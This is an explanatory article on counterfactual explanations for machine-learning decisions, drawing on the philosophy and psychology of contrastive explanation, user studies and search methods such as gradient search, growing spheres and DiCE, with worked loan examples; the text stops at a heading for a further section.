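# Counterfactual explanations in machine learning: why the contrast is intuitive, why good ones are hard to find, and whether they should come from real data

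## What a counterfactual explanation is

A counterfactual explanation accounts for one output of a machine-learning model by describing a change to the input that would make the model give a different, specified output. In the usual example, a bank's model turns down a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the bank tells her that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. The explanation consists of two inputs, two outputs and the difference between them. Because it does not describe the inside of the model, the same form works for a medical risk score, a suspicious card payment, a photograph or a paragraph of text.

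*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) supplied the loan example and a definition that later papers repeat. The closest earlier work was by David Martens and Foster Provost, who in 2014 explained a program's classification of a document by finding the words whose removal would change the class. Wachter and her colleagues were responding to a legal problem. On their reading, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no binding right to an explanation of an automated decision, and companies had reasons to keep their algorithms secret. They wanted something that would still let a person understand a decision, contest it, or do better next time. In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the GDPR does give people "a genuine right to an explanation" of such decisions,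 and that handing over a formula does not satisfy it. For a credit profile, the Court added, it may be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result, which comes close to describing a counterfactual explanation.

### The classifier, its boundary and the definition

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. Its input x is a list of features, such as a loan applicant's income, age and requested amount, and its output f(x) is a class, such as "approve" or "refuse". Many classifiers compute a score, like an estimated probability of default, and compare it with a threshold. Each possible input is a point in a space with one axis for each feature. The decision boundary is the surface in that space where the model's decision changes. If income and loan amount were the only features, one could draw the boundary as a line with approved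 applicants on one side and refused applicants on the other.

To explain a refusal by a counterfactual is to point at a place across that line, preferably a near one. In symbols, take an input x, and let y′ be the output that did not occur and with which the person compares the actual one (the literature calls this the foil: "why refused rather than approved?"). The problem is then to

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

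where d measures the distance between two inputs. The solution x′ is the counterfactual, and the person normally sees only the features in which it differs from x. Wachter and colleagues borrow a phrase from philosophy for this, the "closest possible world" in which the outcome is different. They also warn that the closest one is not always the most helpful. It may turn on something that the applicant cannot alter, while a slightly more distant one turns on something she can, and for that reason they would often offer several.

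Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, define an explanation by features instead of distance. An explanation is a set of features for which changing all of them to some reference value, such as the population average, changes the decision, but changing only some of them does not. The second condition excludes unnecessary features. One refused applicant in their credit data has at least three such explanations: her loan amount is above average, her income is below average, and her credit score, which the data record in two fields, is below average. Changing any one of these three to the average would reverse the refusal.

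### Over the limit: an example

*Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (Keane and Smyth, 2020) uses the example of a hypothetical phone app that predicts whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. An 80 kg man has drunk 6 units in an hour on an empty stomach, and the app predicts that he is over the limit. Keane and Smyth compare his case with two others from a collection of blood-alcohol records.

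| Feature | The man | Case A | Case B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 80 kg | 80 kg | 80 kg |
| Duration of drinking | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Gender | male | male | female |
| Meal | empty | empty | full |
| Units | 6 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Blood alcohol | over | under | under |

Case A gives a short explanation: had he drunk the same amount over an hour and a half, he would have been under. Case B is on the right side of the limit too, but a woman who ate a full meal and drank slightly more over three hours leaves him guessing which of the four differences mattered. Keane and Smyth call A a "good" counterfactual and B a "bad" one, and they draw the line at two differing features. (They treat cases in the data as real experience. For this domain, though, they also generated collections of cases with a mechanical model of blood alcohol, so "real" is best read here as "present in the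 data".)

Four criteria distinguish A from B, or would distinguish both from worse candidates. They were in use when Keane and Smyth wrote, and they still are. *CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark for counterfactual methods, includes measures of all four.

A counterfactual is valid if the altered input changes the model's output to the specified one. The bottom row of the table gives the label attached to each case, and the model can get a case wrong, so A is a valid counterfactual only if the app's output for A is "under". Methods that draw on stored cases therefore run the model on every counterfactual they propose to show. With more than two classes, Smyth and Keane (2021), in *A Few Good Counterfactuals*, use the stricter test, which requires the output to be the particular class they were aiming for rather than just any different class.

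Proximity is how close the altered input is to the original, and sparsity is how few features differ. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025) observe in *counterfactuals*, which presents a software package of that name, that the two tend to go together because an input with few changes usually stays close. But an input can have one without the other. A man who spread his 6 units over twelve hours differs from the man in our example in only one feature, yet is far from him. Someone who differs slightly in weight, duration and units is near, but the explanation has three parts. Proximity also makes validity harder to achieve, since inputs that are close together tend to get similar outputs.

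Plausibility is whether the altered input could occur in the domain. Both A and B pass by construction. "If you weighed 400 kg, you would be under the limit" might be valid and sparse, but it is useless. Researchers usually measure plausibility by closeness to real data. Dandl and colleagues use the distance to the nearest training cases, and *CEL* uses the likelihood of the altered input under a statistical model of the data. A related criterion, actionability, is whether the person could make the change. Case B is plausible as a description of somebody, but it fails this criterion as advice to our man because it changes his gender.

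### Three ways to measure distance

Proximity means nothing until someone has chosen d. Three measures come up repeatedly in this literature.

- Hamming distance is the number of features that differ. It is 1 for case A and 4 for case B, and it doubles as the usual measure of sparsity.
- Gower distance is an average over all features, in which a numerical feature contributes its difference divided by its range in the data, and a categorical feature contributes 0 if the values match and 1 if they do not.
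- Manhattan distance scaled by the median absolute deviation (MAD) is the sum over features of |x_j − x′_j| / MAD_j, where MAD_j is the median distance of feature j's values from their own median.

If durations in the data span 5 hours and units span 10, case A has a Gower distance of (0.5/5)/5 = 0.02 from the man. For case B, duration contributes 0.4, gender and meal contribute 1 each, and units contribute 0.05, giving a distance of 2.45/5 = 0.49. The two categorical features, gender and meal, account for 2 of the 2.45. The formula gives a difference in meal two and a half times the weight of two extra hours by convention, although the right weighting depends on facts about alcohol.

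Wachter and colleagues proposed the MAD-scaled measure as a sensible first choice, to be refined for the task. Dividing by the MAD makes a large change cheap in a feature that varies a lot anyway, outliers hardly affect it, and sums of absolute differences favour solutions in which most features stay put. (It needs some care with yes/no features. If more than half the cases share one value, the MAD is zero and the division fails, a problem that Gower distance does not have.)

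The choice of distance greatly changed the explanation in their experiment with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7, an entrance-exam score of 18.3 and a below-average prediction, and they asked what would have made the prediction average. Under ordinary squared distance, the answer was to raise the grade-point average to 8.4, on a scale that ends around 4, and the exam score to 20.6. Under the MAD-scaled distance, the grade-point average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9. Which counterfactual is "closest" therefore depends on a modelling decision, which is worth checking whenever one method reports better proximity than another.

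### How it differs from a list of feature weights

The main alternative to counterfactuals, at least for tables of data, is a list of weights that give each feature's share in the output. SHAP, a popular method of this kind, starts with all features at their default values, switches them one by one to the values of the case being explained, records how much the output changes at each step, and averages over all possible orders. Fernández-Loría and colleagues use a credit refusal to show what such a list omits. Even if income and loan amount carry the largest weights, we can't tell from the weights whether changing one of them would have been enough to get the credit, whether both had to change, or whether even changing both would have failed.

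Their argument can be proved with any two yes/no features. Suppose one system flags a card payment if it comes from abroad *or* from a casino, and another flags it only if it comes from abroad *and* from a casino. Both flag a payment from a foreign casino. If the features are switched on one at a time, the first triggers the flag and gets all the credit in the "or" system, while the second does in the "and" system. Averaged over the two possible orders, each feature gets a weight of 0.5 in both systems, even though the rules are different. The counterfactuals differ, because avoiding the flag requires changing both features in the "or" system, while changing either one is enough in the "and" system.

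They also construct a scoring rule with three features. The third gets the largest weight, 10 against 6 for each of the others, because it raises the score a great deal. But it does so only when the score has already passed the threshold, so it never affects the decision.

Weights are still useful, and Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that the methods were built for a different task, explaining scores. Counterfactuals are also limited, because each one describes only one way across the decision boundary. In the law-school experiment, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race as well as their exam score, which is good evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But as Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

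### A claim about the model and a claim about the world

Suppose the app's output switches to "under" when the duration goes from 1 hour to 1.5. This is a fact about the app that anyone can check by typing in the new number. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that this makes the causes of a computer system's decision easier to establish than the causes of natural events, because one can run the alternative and see the result. The app's output doesn't establish whether the man's blood alcohol would have been under the limit, since that depends on his body.

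The two are easy to confuse. Keane and Smyth read case A as advice that if he stopped drinking for 30 minutes, he could be under the limit. This is plausible because alcohol levels do fall with time, but it depends on the app being right about the world, and validity guarantees only what the app would output. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a man who trusts people because they are Capricorns. If he trusts a woman for this reason, he would not have trusted her had she been born in another month, but this only explains his decision and tells us nothing about Capricorns.

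This gap has practical consequences for loans. A counterfactual that changes only income holds every other feature fixed, but Dandl and colleagues point out that higher pay tends to come with a new position and more experience, and so with a higher age. The model's output may respond to those changes too. They conclude that counterfactuals that ignore causal relations are generally unsuitable as recommendations for getting a different result in future, though they may hint at a direction. Such counterfactuals can still expose a model that misrepresents the world. If a *lower* income would have secured the loan, comparing that result with what one knows about lending shows that something is wrong with the model.

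### Where the altered input comes from

The definition leaves open where x′ is to be found, and there are three main sources.

A natural counterfactual is a real case from the data, like A and B. The obvious candidate is the nearest unlike neighbour, which is the closest real case that receives a different output from the model. The WhatIf method, one of three in Dandl and colleagues' package, returns this neighbour.

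A perturbed counterfactual comes from changing the input's values until the output changes, without reference to other real cases. Wachter and colleagues' method works this way. The search can stop just past the decision boundary, at a value such as a duration of 1.37 hours. It can also suggest a change that no seller could make, such as Smyth and Keane's example of a house with 2.32 bedrooms.

An assembled counterfactual combines the original's feature values with values taken from real cases. NICE, another method in the package, finds a near neighbour that the model correctly puts in a different class. It then copies the neighbour's values into the original, one at a time, choosing the most promising at each step, until the output changes. Copying from case B, it might first give our man the full meal, then add the three hours if the output is still "over". He would keep his gender and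 his 6 units.

The names vary from paper to paper. Smyth and Keane call natural counterfactuals "native", assembled ones "endogenous" and perturbed ones "exogenous", whereas *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (2024) uses "endogenous" for whole real cases too. The three kinds differ in how plausible they are and how close they can be to the original case. Natural counterfactuals are plausible because they are real cases, but in most data sets few differ from the original in only a feature or two. Perturbed ones can be as close as one likes, but there may be no real case like them. Assembled ones contain only values found in the data, but may combine them in ways that never occur, such as an age of 19 with thirty years of work experience.

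## Why explanations in the form of a contrast are easy to understand

Natural, perturbed and assembled counterfactuals all explain why a model gave one output rather than another. If an applicant asks why the bank refused her a loan, there are many correct answers: she earns £30,000, the bank trained its model on past defaults, somebody chose the threshold, and she needed a loan in the first place. If she asks why the bank refused her rather than approving her, most of these no longer answer the question, because successful applicants also needed a loan and faced the same model and threshold. Only the differences between her case and an approved one remain.

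Hilton (1991) uses the atomic bombing of Japan as an example. The war between the United States and Japan was a necessary condition of the bombing. But the war doesn't explain why the United States dropped the bomb rather than fighting the same war without it, because the war is present in both cases. People seldom state the comparison they have in mind, and a different comparison changes the question. Someone who asks why the United States bombed Japan may want to know why it bombed Japan rather than North Korea, or why it dropped the bomb at all.

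### From contrast classes to differences

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. In his theory, three things determine which question someone is asking. The topic is the fact to be explained, for instance that a metal conductor is warped. The contrast class is the set of alternatives being considered, including the topic. The relevance relation determines what kind of reason counts as an answer, such as a cause or a purpose. For a lender's model, the contrast class might be "approve", "refuse" and "refer to a member of staff", and a foil is any member that did not happen. The questioner assumes that the topic is true and the other members are false, and if she is wrong, she needs to be corrected rather than given an answer.

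Van Fraassen shows why relevance matters with a story about a tower and its shadow. The tower's owner says the shadow is long because the tower is tall, but his housemaid says he built the tower that tall so that its shadow would reach the spot where he had once declared his love. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen had no proper way to restrict the relevance relation, so almost anything could count as an explanation. I think the objection is fair to the theory as a whole, but the contrast class still works as an account of what people are asking.

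The philosopher David Lewis proposed a stricter test in 1986. He held that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we must cite a cause of the first that would not have helped cause the second, had the second happened instead. His example was his own trip in 1979 to Monash University in Australia, when he might have gone to Oxford. The invitation from Monash explains why he went there rather than to Oxford. His wish to see good friends was also a cause of the trip, but it doesn't explain the choice because he had good friends in Oxford too.

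Peter Lipton noticed that a cause can pass Lewis's test without explaining the contrast. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, Lipton points out in *Making a Difference*, the invitation from Monash would no longer explain why he went there rather than to Oxford. Yet it would still pass the test, since an invitation to Monash would never have caused a trip to Oxford. Under Lipton's own proposal, which he called the difference condition in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), one explains why P rather than Q by citing a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q. For example, if Smith developed paresis, a late effect of untreated syphilis, and Jones did not, Smith's syphilis explains the contrast only if Jones never had the disease.

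Case A in the over-the-limit example fits this condition well, because only the duration of drinking can have made the difference. Lipton admits that real cases usually have several differences, as case B does, and he doesn't say how an explanation should handle them. He also doesn't define "corresponding", though in a table of features the columns largely determine which values correspond.

### Asking what would have been different

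The idea of the closest possible world comes from Lewis's earlier book *Counterfactuals* (1973). Roughly, "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true if C holds in the worlds most like ours in which A is true. In the loan example, A is an income of £45,000 and C is an approval. Lewis did not offer a single formula for resemblance, so anyone who writes a program to find counterfactuals has to choose a distance d to measure it.

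But the search for a counterfactual explanation runs in the other direction, from the approval back to what the input would have been. Lipton calls such conditionals "backward" and agrees with Lewis that they are much vaguer than forward ones. For example, if a runner had never trained, he would have lost the race. But if he had lost the race, it is unclear what would have been different beforehand. He might have trained less, or someone else might have trained more.

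According to Lipton, a specific contrast reduces this vagueness in two ways, which he calls focussing and fixing. Focussing narrows the outcome. It is easier to say what would have been different if the runner had lost to one named rival than if he had simply not won. Fixing holds part of the past constant. If we ask why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, the drought explains it, since the government lacked adequate food reserves in those years too and we hold that constant. If we compare India with other countries that had the same drought, we hold the drought constant, and the lack of reserves explains the famine.

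The definition of a counterfactual explanation narrows the question by specifying the output y′, and keeps as much of the input fixed as possible by minimising d(x, x′). This justifies the optimisation problem better than convenience does, although the choice of d still determines which parts of the input stay fixed when some of it must change.

Lipton's argument also affects the choice between real and invented cases. He thinks that when we compare Smith with Jones, we would prefer to compare Smith with himself in a world where he stayed healthy, but we use Jones because we can't observe that world. With a computer model, we can make that comparison, so we don't need a real second case to find out what the model would do, though we may still need one to find out what would happen in the world.

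Contrasts also spare us from giving a complete account. Under the older deductive-nomological model, explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and particular conditions. Lipton imagines asking why his car is belching black smoke and receiving such a derivation in full. It would be of little use for repairs, since many of the causes of the smoke are also causes of the car's normal running, and removing one of those might stop the engine. He needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. Similarly, a neural network's output follows from its parameters, but a refused applicant could not tell from a printout of them all what to change.

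### Which alternatives come to mind

Psychologists have also studied how people imagine alternatives to an event. Kahneman and Miller (1986), in *Norm Theory*, argued that people judge an event against alternatives that the event itself brings to mind, as well as against what they expected beforehand. The more easily those alternatives come to mind, the more abnormal the event seems. In one of their scenarios, a man who almost never picks up hitchhikers gives one a lift and is robbed, and the same happens to a man who often picks them up. When asked which man would feel more regret, 88% of participants chose the first. His usual behaviour makes it easy to imagine an alternative in which he wasn't robbed.

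Later work found other regularities, many of which the psychologist Ruth Byrne collected. People tend to imagine undoing recent events. If two players win a prize only when their coins match, and the first tosses heads and the second tails, most people think "if only the second had tossed heads", although changing either toss would have won the prize. People also prefer to undo events that someone could control. When a man in a story gets home too late to save his wife, readers change his decision to stop for a beer more readily than the obstacles on the road. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, add that such thoughts arise spontaneously, and more often after bad or unexpected results, and a refused loan is both bad and unexpected for many applicants.

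Ordinary distance measures don't include these preferences, so a program that minimises d has no information about which of the applicant's circumstances are recent, which are unusual for her and which she could have controlled, unless someone adds it. She might first think that she should not have changed jobs in March, while the program proposes a smaller loan. The psychological research is good evidence that people find counterfactual thinking natural, but weaker evidence that they will find a particular computed counterfactual natural.

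The theory of mental models may explain how the counterfactual form helps. According to Byrne and others who work with the theory, someone who understands a counterfactual keeps two possibilities in mind, the actual one and the imagined one. "You are over the limit because you drank quickly" mentions only the first. "If you had drunk more slowly, you would have been under" prompts the listener to think of both. Having to keep both in mind is also a reason to limit the differences between them. Keane and Smyth suspect that there is a better argument for this sparsity than the usual one, which is that working memory is limited. They cite experiments on learning categories, in which people dealing with unfamiliar items preferred those that differed in a single feature, unless they knew of some dependency between features. When they wrote, nobody had specifically tested the psychological argument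 for sparsity on explanations of AI systems.

### Experiments on whether the form helps

Tim Miller's review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) did much to bring ideas about explanation from psychology to software. White and d'Avila Garcez (2021) report in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* that the review covered over 250 papers from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and that Miller considered the contrastive nature of explanation perhaps his most important finding. But these papers were mostly about how people explain things to each other. Kuhl and colleagues complain that researchers often assume counterfactual explanations help software users, and they cite a review in which only about one in three studies of such explanations included any evaluation with users.

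In an early test, reported in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) showed over 200 people examples of a simple system's behaviour with different kinds of explanation, or none, and then tested their understanding. Explanations of why the system had acted as it did improved understanding and trust. Explanations of why it had *not* acted otherwise were less effective. Explanations of what would happen under other inputs, and of how to obtain another output, were the closest to today's counterfactuals, but they were not reliably better than no explanation.

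Supporters of counterfactuals often cite a more favourable study, *Explaining Models* (Dodge and colleagues, 2019). It compared four styles of explanation for a biased classifier that predicted reoffending, and Keane and Smyth summarise the outcome as a win for the counterfactual style. However, the participants were judging whether the system was fair. A counterfactual that changes only a defendant's race is an effective way to expose unequal treatment, but this doesn't show that people who read such explanations can predict what the model will do next.

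Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, measured how well people could predict a system's decisions and, separately, what they thought of its explanations. The 127 participants learned about a simple system that judged whether people were over the alcohol limit. Each was given counterfactual explanations, causal explanations ("because...") or only descriptions. Those given counterfactuals predicted the system's decisions more accurately than those given descriptions, but no more accurately than those given causal explanations. But they were more satisfied with their explanations, and trusted them more, than the participants given causal explanations.

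Lenart Celar and Byrne (2023) ran four experiments, with 731 participants in total, on alcohol limits and the less familiar subject of chemical safety. In the first, participants again judged counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations but did not predict the system's decisions any better with them. In a second, participants made their own decisions instead of predicting the system's, and counterfactuals improved their accuracy more than causal explanations did. The benefit over causal explanations may therefore depend on the task.

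Counterfactual explanations may have tied with causal ones because both groups had a contrast in mind, even though only one group saw it written out. When a system has only two outputs, "because you drank quickly" already suggests that drinking slowly would have led to the other one. The ties therefore don't show that contrast is useless. Comparing counterfactuals with no explanation is a cleaner test of whether a contrast helps at all, and Warren and colleagues found a gain in that comparison. Kuhl and colleagues found one too, using an online game in which players learn by trial and error how to feed a group of aliens. Players who saw counterfactuals close to their own choices did better than players who saw no explanation.

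*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa et al., 2021) gives a reason not to rely on how helpful an explanation feels. In the study, people saw advice on insulin doses for diabetes with a contrastive explanation based on rules, one based on examples, or no explanation. The rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system, but neither form improved their performance on the task, and both seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong. Making explanations more satisfying can therefore do harm unless the system is nearly always right.

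All these systems were simple enough for a participant to learn within one session. The results support the claims that a counterfactual is often better than no explanation and that people like counterfactuals, but they don't establish that a counterfactual teaches people more about a model than a well-written causal sentence would.

### What a contrast leaves out

Some philosophers doubt that all explanations are contrastive. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, gives the example of a person who wants to know which input led to a bank's decision about her, perhaps only to check whether the bank recorded her income correctly. The answer is part of the explanation even though she didn't ask for a contrast. If the model is a short formula with a few variables, the bank could show it to her, and she could work out every counterfactual herself.

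Räz's more serious worry is that a contrast leaves out whatever it holds fixed. The standard question is which nearby input would have got a different output from the same model. This directs attention to how the applicant should change, when perhaps the bank should have used another model. He mentions Cynthia Rudin's argument that in some settings an interpretable model would perform just as well as an opaque one, which might be sufficient grounds to challenge the decision. This is an objection to offering only one kind of contrast. "Why this model rather than a simpler one?" is also a contrastive question, though searching over altered inputs can't answer it, and Räz himself recommends contrasts between models and between data sets.

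White and d'Avila Garcez accept that explanations are contrastive but argue that an altered input is not enough. In their example, a bank's model refuses Mr Jones, who earns $32,000, and the counterfactual is an income of $35,000. He cannot tell from this whether the model responds gradually to income or ignores it completely until it reaches exactly $35,000. He also does not learn that $34,000 might be enough if he enrolled on an MBA. They draw on the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that a causal explanation needs a generalisation relating changes in the causes to changes in the effect. They remark that a physicist would look for the governing equation rather than settle for a few instances.

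White and d'Avila Garcez's method, CLEAR, supplies both counterfactuals and a regression equation that approximates the model's behaviour around one input. Each counterfactual is exact, but only at a single point. In their example from a data set of adults' incomes, a neural network gives a person a probability of 0.26 of earning over $50,000. Changing the person's status to "married" raises the network's output to 0.57, whereas the equation predicts 0.61. The error of 0.04 indicates how far to trust the equation. But the equation is harder to read than a counterfactual because it can contain interactions and exponents, and White and d'Avila Garcez concede that a bank customer may only want to know which features counted most.

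An altered input can also hide how the causes combine. Suppose the bank explains why it flagged the card payment at a foreign casino by pointing to a payment to a local grocer, which its system let through. The payments differ in both location and type of merchant, so four rules fit: the system might flag foreign payments, casino payments, payments with either feature, or only those with both. If the rule is "either", each feature would have been enough by itself, which philosophers call overdetermination. The simplest counterfactual test of a cause then fails. The system would still have flagged the payment if it had gone to a domestic casino or a foreign grocer, so changing one feature at a time makes it seem that neither matters.

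The reader can settle the question by running the model on the two mixed payments, one to a foreign grocer and one to a local casino. The number of mixed cases grows quickly, though, since k differing features give 2^k − 2 of them, or 14 for the four differences in case B. A good search can save the reader some of this work by guaranteeing that no smaller part of the change would reverse the decision, which is the second condition in Fernández-Loría and colleagues' definition. If the model has only two outputs, this guarantee means that changing all but one of the features leaves the original decision in place. Each feature in the set, left as it was, is therefore enough to preserve the decision when all the others change.

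A minimal counterfactual with two or more changes is therefore a sign that the outcome was overdetermined, at least for the values chosen in the changes. Readers could easily conclude the opposite. "If the payment had been neither foreign nor to a casino, we would not have flagged it" sounds as if the flag required both features, when either would have triggered it. A bank could prevent this misunderstanding by adding that either feature was enough.

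The remaining difficulty is that the system may explain a different contrast from the one the person asked about. When a model has two possible outputs, only one output can be the foil, but a hospital's model might assign patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or discharge. A slightly low oxygen level could explain why a patient is on the ward rather than at home, but not why she isn't in intensive care, which may be what her family wants to know. A search that accepts any different output will tend to return whichever is easiest to reach, even if the family asked about another. Smyth and Keane's stricter test of validity avoids this, provided that someone has specified the right output.

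Even when a model has only two outputs, people can have different comparisons in mind. A refused applicant may want to know why the bank refused her but approved her colleague, or why it refused her now but approved her last year. Each question compares her current application with a real one, and the nearest point across the decision boundary may be unrelated to it. The bank could ask her which comparison she means, and it would then need her colleague's record or her own old one to answer.

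## Searching by altering the input

If a bank has no other application to compare with a refused one, it can create a comparison by altering the refused applicant's details until its model approves her. Programs that do this differ in how much access to the model they need and in how they choose the next alteration to try.

### Following the gradient

Wachter and colleagues adapted the procedure that engineers use to train a neural network. In training, the examples stay fixed while an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors. To find a counterfactual, they keep the weights fixed and adjust the input, looking for the x′ that minimises

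λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's numerical score rather than a class, and y′ is the score that the altered input should get. The first term is the squared gap between these scores, which is large if the input hardly changes. The second term is the distance between the original input and the altered one, so it is large if the input changes a lot.

The number λ sets how much weight the remaining gap between the score and the target gets relative to distance. When λ is small, the best solution barely changes the application, which is still refused. So the program starts with a small λ, solves the problem and checks the score, then raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough to the target. As λ grows, the problem approaches the one in the definition.

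For each value of λ, the optimiser computes a gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each feature on the whole expression, and moves the input slightly in the direction that lowers the expression's value. The search can end in a local minimum, a point better than those around it but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore start several runs from random values and keep the best result.

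Gradient-based search works only if the model's output changes smoothly with its input, as in a neural network or a logistic regression. In a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the output stays flat until some feature passes a threshold and then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The bank's search program usually also needs the model's weights to compute gradients, though the applicant never needs to see them.

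### A refused loan

Suppose a bank computes

score = 0.08 · income − 0.5 · debts − 2

with income in thousands, and approves anyone who scores 0 or above. An applicant with an income of 30 and 2 debts scores 2.4 − 1 − 2 = −0.6. The median absolute deviations are 10 for income and 1 for debts, so under the MAD-scaled Manhattan distance a change of 10 thousand in income costs as much as a change of one debt.

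She could close the gap of 0.6 by raising her income alone, which takes 0.6/0.08 = 7.5 thousand and has a cost of 0.75. Reducing her debts alone would take 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 debts, at a cost of 1.2. Per unit of cost, income adds 0.8 to the score and debts add 0.5, however much has already changed, so the lowest-cost solution changes only income.

Scaled Euclidean distance gives a different answer. Let u be the change in income divided by 10, and v the reduction in debts. We now minimise u² + v² subject to 0.8u + 0.5v = 0.6. Because the changes are squared, each further bit of change adds more to the sum than the last, so a small enough reduction in debts adds almost nothing and is always worth making. At the minimum, the two changes are in proportion to their effects, so u = 0.8t and v = 0.5t. Substituting gives 0.89t = 0.6, so t is about 0.67, u about 0.54 and v about 0.34. Her income rises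 by about 5.4 thousand and her debts fall by about 0.34, for a distance of 0.64, compared with 0.75 if only her income changes. This would leave her with 1.66 debts, which is impossible because the number of debts must be whole.

The example also shows what raising λ does. With the Manhattan distance and a target of exactly 0:

| λ | Income in the solution | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30.0 (no change) | −0.6 |
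| 10 | 36.7 | −0.06 |
| 100 | 37.4 | −0.006 |

The score approaches 0 from below without reaching it, so the bank would refuse all of these applications. Aiming slightly above the threshold solves this. With a target of 0.05, the score turns positive once λ exceeds 12.5.

In the law-school data used by Wachter and colleagues, race is coded as 0 for white and 1 for black, but their search returned impossible values such as 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0. They fixed this by running the search once with race held at 0 and once with race held at 1, then keeping the result closer to the original data point. This can produce an absurd value in another variable instead. For one student, the unrestricted search set race to −1.0 and raised the grade-point average only to 2.9, while the restricted search raised the average to 8.4.

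The same remedy works better for the loan. With 2 debts the applicant needs a raise of 7.5 thousand, with 1 debt she needs 1.25 thousand, and with none she needs no raise. The counterfactual with 2 debts is now the closest under either distance. This took three runs, but ten features with three possible values each would need 59,049 runs.

### Searching with queries alone

Someone outside the bank usually can't compute a gradient, but may be able to submit invented applications and see the decisions. *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2017) presents a method called growing spheres for people in this position. Its example is a physician who uses a diagnostic tool without knowing what kind of model it contains or which patients it was trained on. The method needs numerical features on a common scale.

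1. Draw many random points within a small radius of the original input, and run the model on each.
2. If any point gets a different output, halve the radius and draw again, until none does. This guards against overlooking a nearer part of the decision boundary.
3. Draw points in a thin shell around that ball, then in the next shell out, and so on until some point gets a different output. Keep the closest such point.
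4. Put the feature that changed least back to its original value, then the next least, for as long as the output stays different.

Laugel and colleagues tried this on a random forest that used 58 features to predict whether an article on the news site Mashable would get more than 1,400 shares. For one article that the model predicted would not, the final counterfactual changed only two features. The least-shared Mashable article that the article referred to would have needed 2,016 more shares, and a measure of the popularity of the article's own keywords would have had to be 913 higher.

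Sampling in random directions takes many queries. In 58 dimensions, a step in a random direction typically moves only about an eighth of its length (1/√58) along the most useful direction, so a typical sample must travel nearly eight times as far as the best possible one to cross a flat boundary. Growing spheres compensates by drawing many points, and Laugel and colleagues drew 10,000 at a time.

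Step 4 doesn't always find the simplest explanation. If we scale the loan features by their MADs, the expanding sphere first touches the boundary near an income of 35.4 and 1.66 debts. Resetting debts to 2 lowers the score to −0.17 and the loan is refused again, so the program keeps both changes. It misses the solution that changes only income, because that solution needs a larger change in income and step 4 can only undo changes.

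Some methods still look for any input that changes the output and then refine it. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes one, CFNOW, which handles tables, images and text by first converting them all into table-like features.

### Several counterfactuals at once

The loan applicant might find it easier to pay off one debt and earn 1.25 thousand more than to earn 7.5 thousand more. A search for the single closest counterfactual will never tell her about this option. Wachter and colleagues suggested that restarts from random values could supply alternatives, since different runs may end in different minima. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, made variety part of the objective instead. Their method, DiCE, looks for k counterfactuals c₁, …, c_k together, by minimising

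average of yloss(f(c_i), y′) + λ₁ · average of d(c_i, x) − λ₂ · det(K)

The first two terms correspond to those in Wachter's objective, except that yloss does not penalise a score for going too far past the threshold. It is zero once the model's raw score is at least 1 on the desired side, which for a logistic model means a probability of at least 0.73. The counterfactual is less likely to sit right on the boundary, but it is also further from the original input. In the loan example, reaching a score of 1 through income alone requires raising income to 50 thousand rather than 37.5 thousand.

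The third term rewards diversity. K is a table with a row and a column for each counterfactual, and its entry for c_i and c_j is 1/(1 + d(c_i, c_j)), which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. For two counterfactuals with similarity s, the determinant det(K) is 1 − s². The applicant's two options, an income of 37.5 with 2 debts and an income of 31.25 with 1 debt, have a scaled Manhattan distance of 1.625, so s is 0.38 and the determinant is 0.85. If the second option were instead an income of 38.5 with 2 debts, the determinant would be 0.17. Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1, and at those weights the first pair's gain in diversity far outweighs its extra distance.

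*Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) mentions a simpler possible measure of diversity, the average distance between pairs of counterfactuals. But this average is high for a set of two identical counterfactuals and another identical pair far away, although the set offers only two options. The determinant of K is zero for this set, because K has identical rows. This may be one reason why newer methods, such as the one in *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025), still use the determinant.

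Mothilal and colleagues compared DiCE with random restarts on neural networks trained on four data sets. Nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even at ten per person. Random restarts did as well on one data set of loans, but on COMPAS, a data set of criminal defendants with only one numerical feature, most of the ten counterfactuals they produced were duplicates or invalid. DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original inputs than those from random restarts, as expected from a method that rewards them for spreading out.

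### Letting candidates compete

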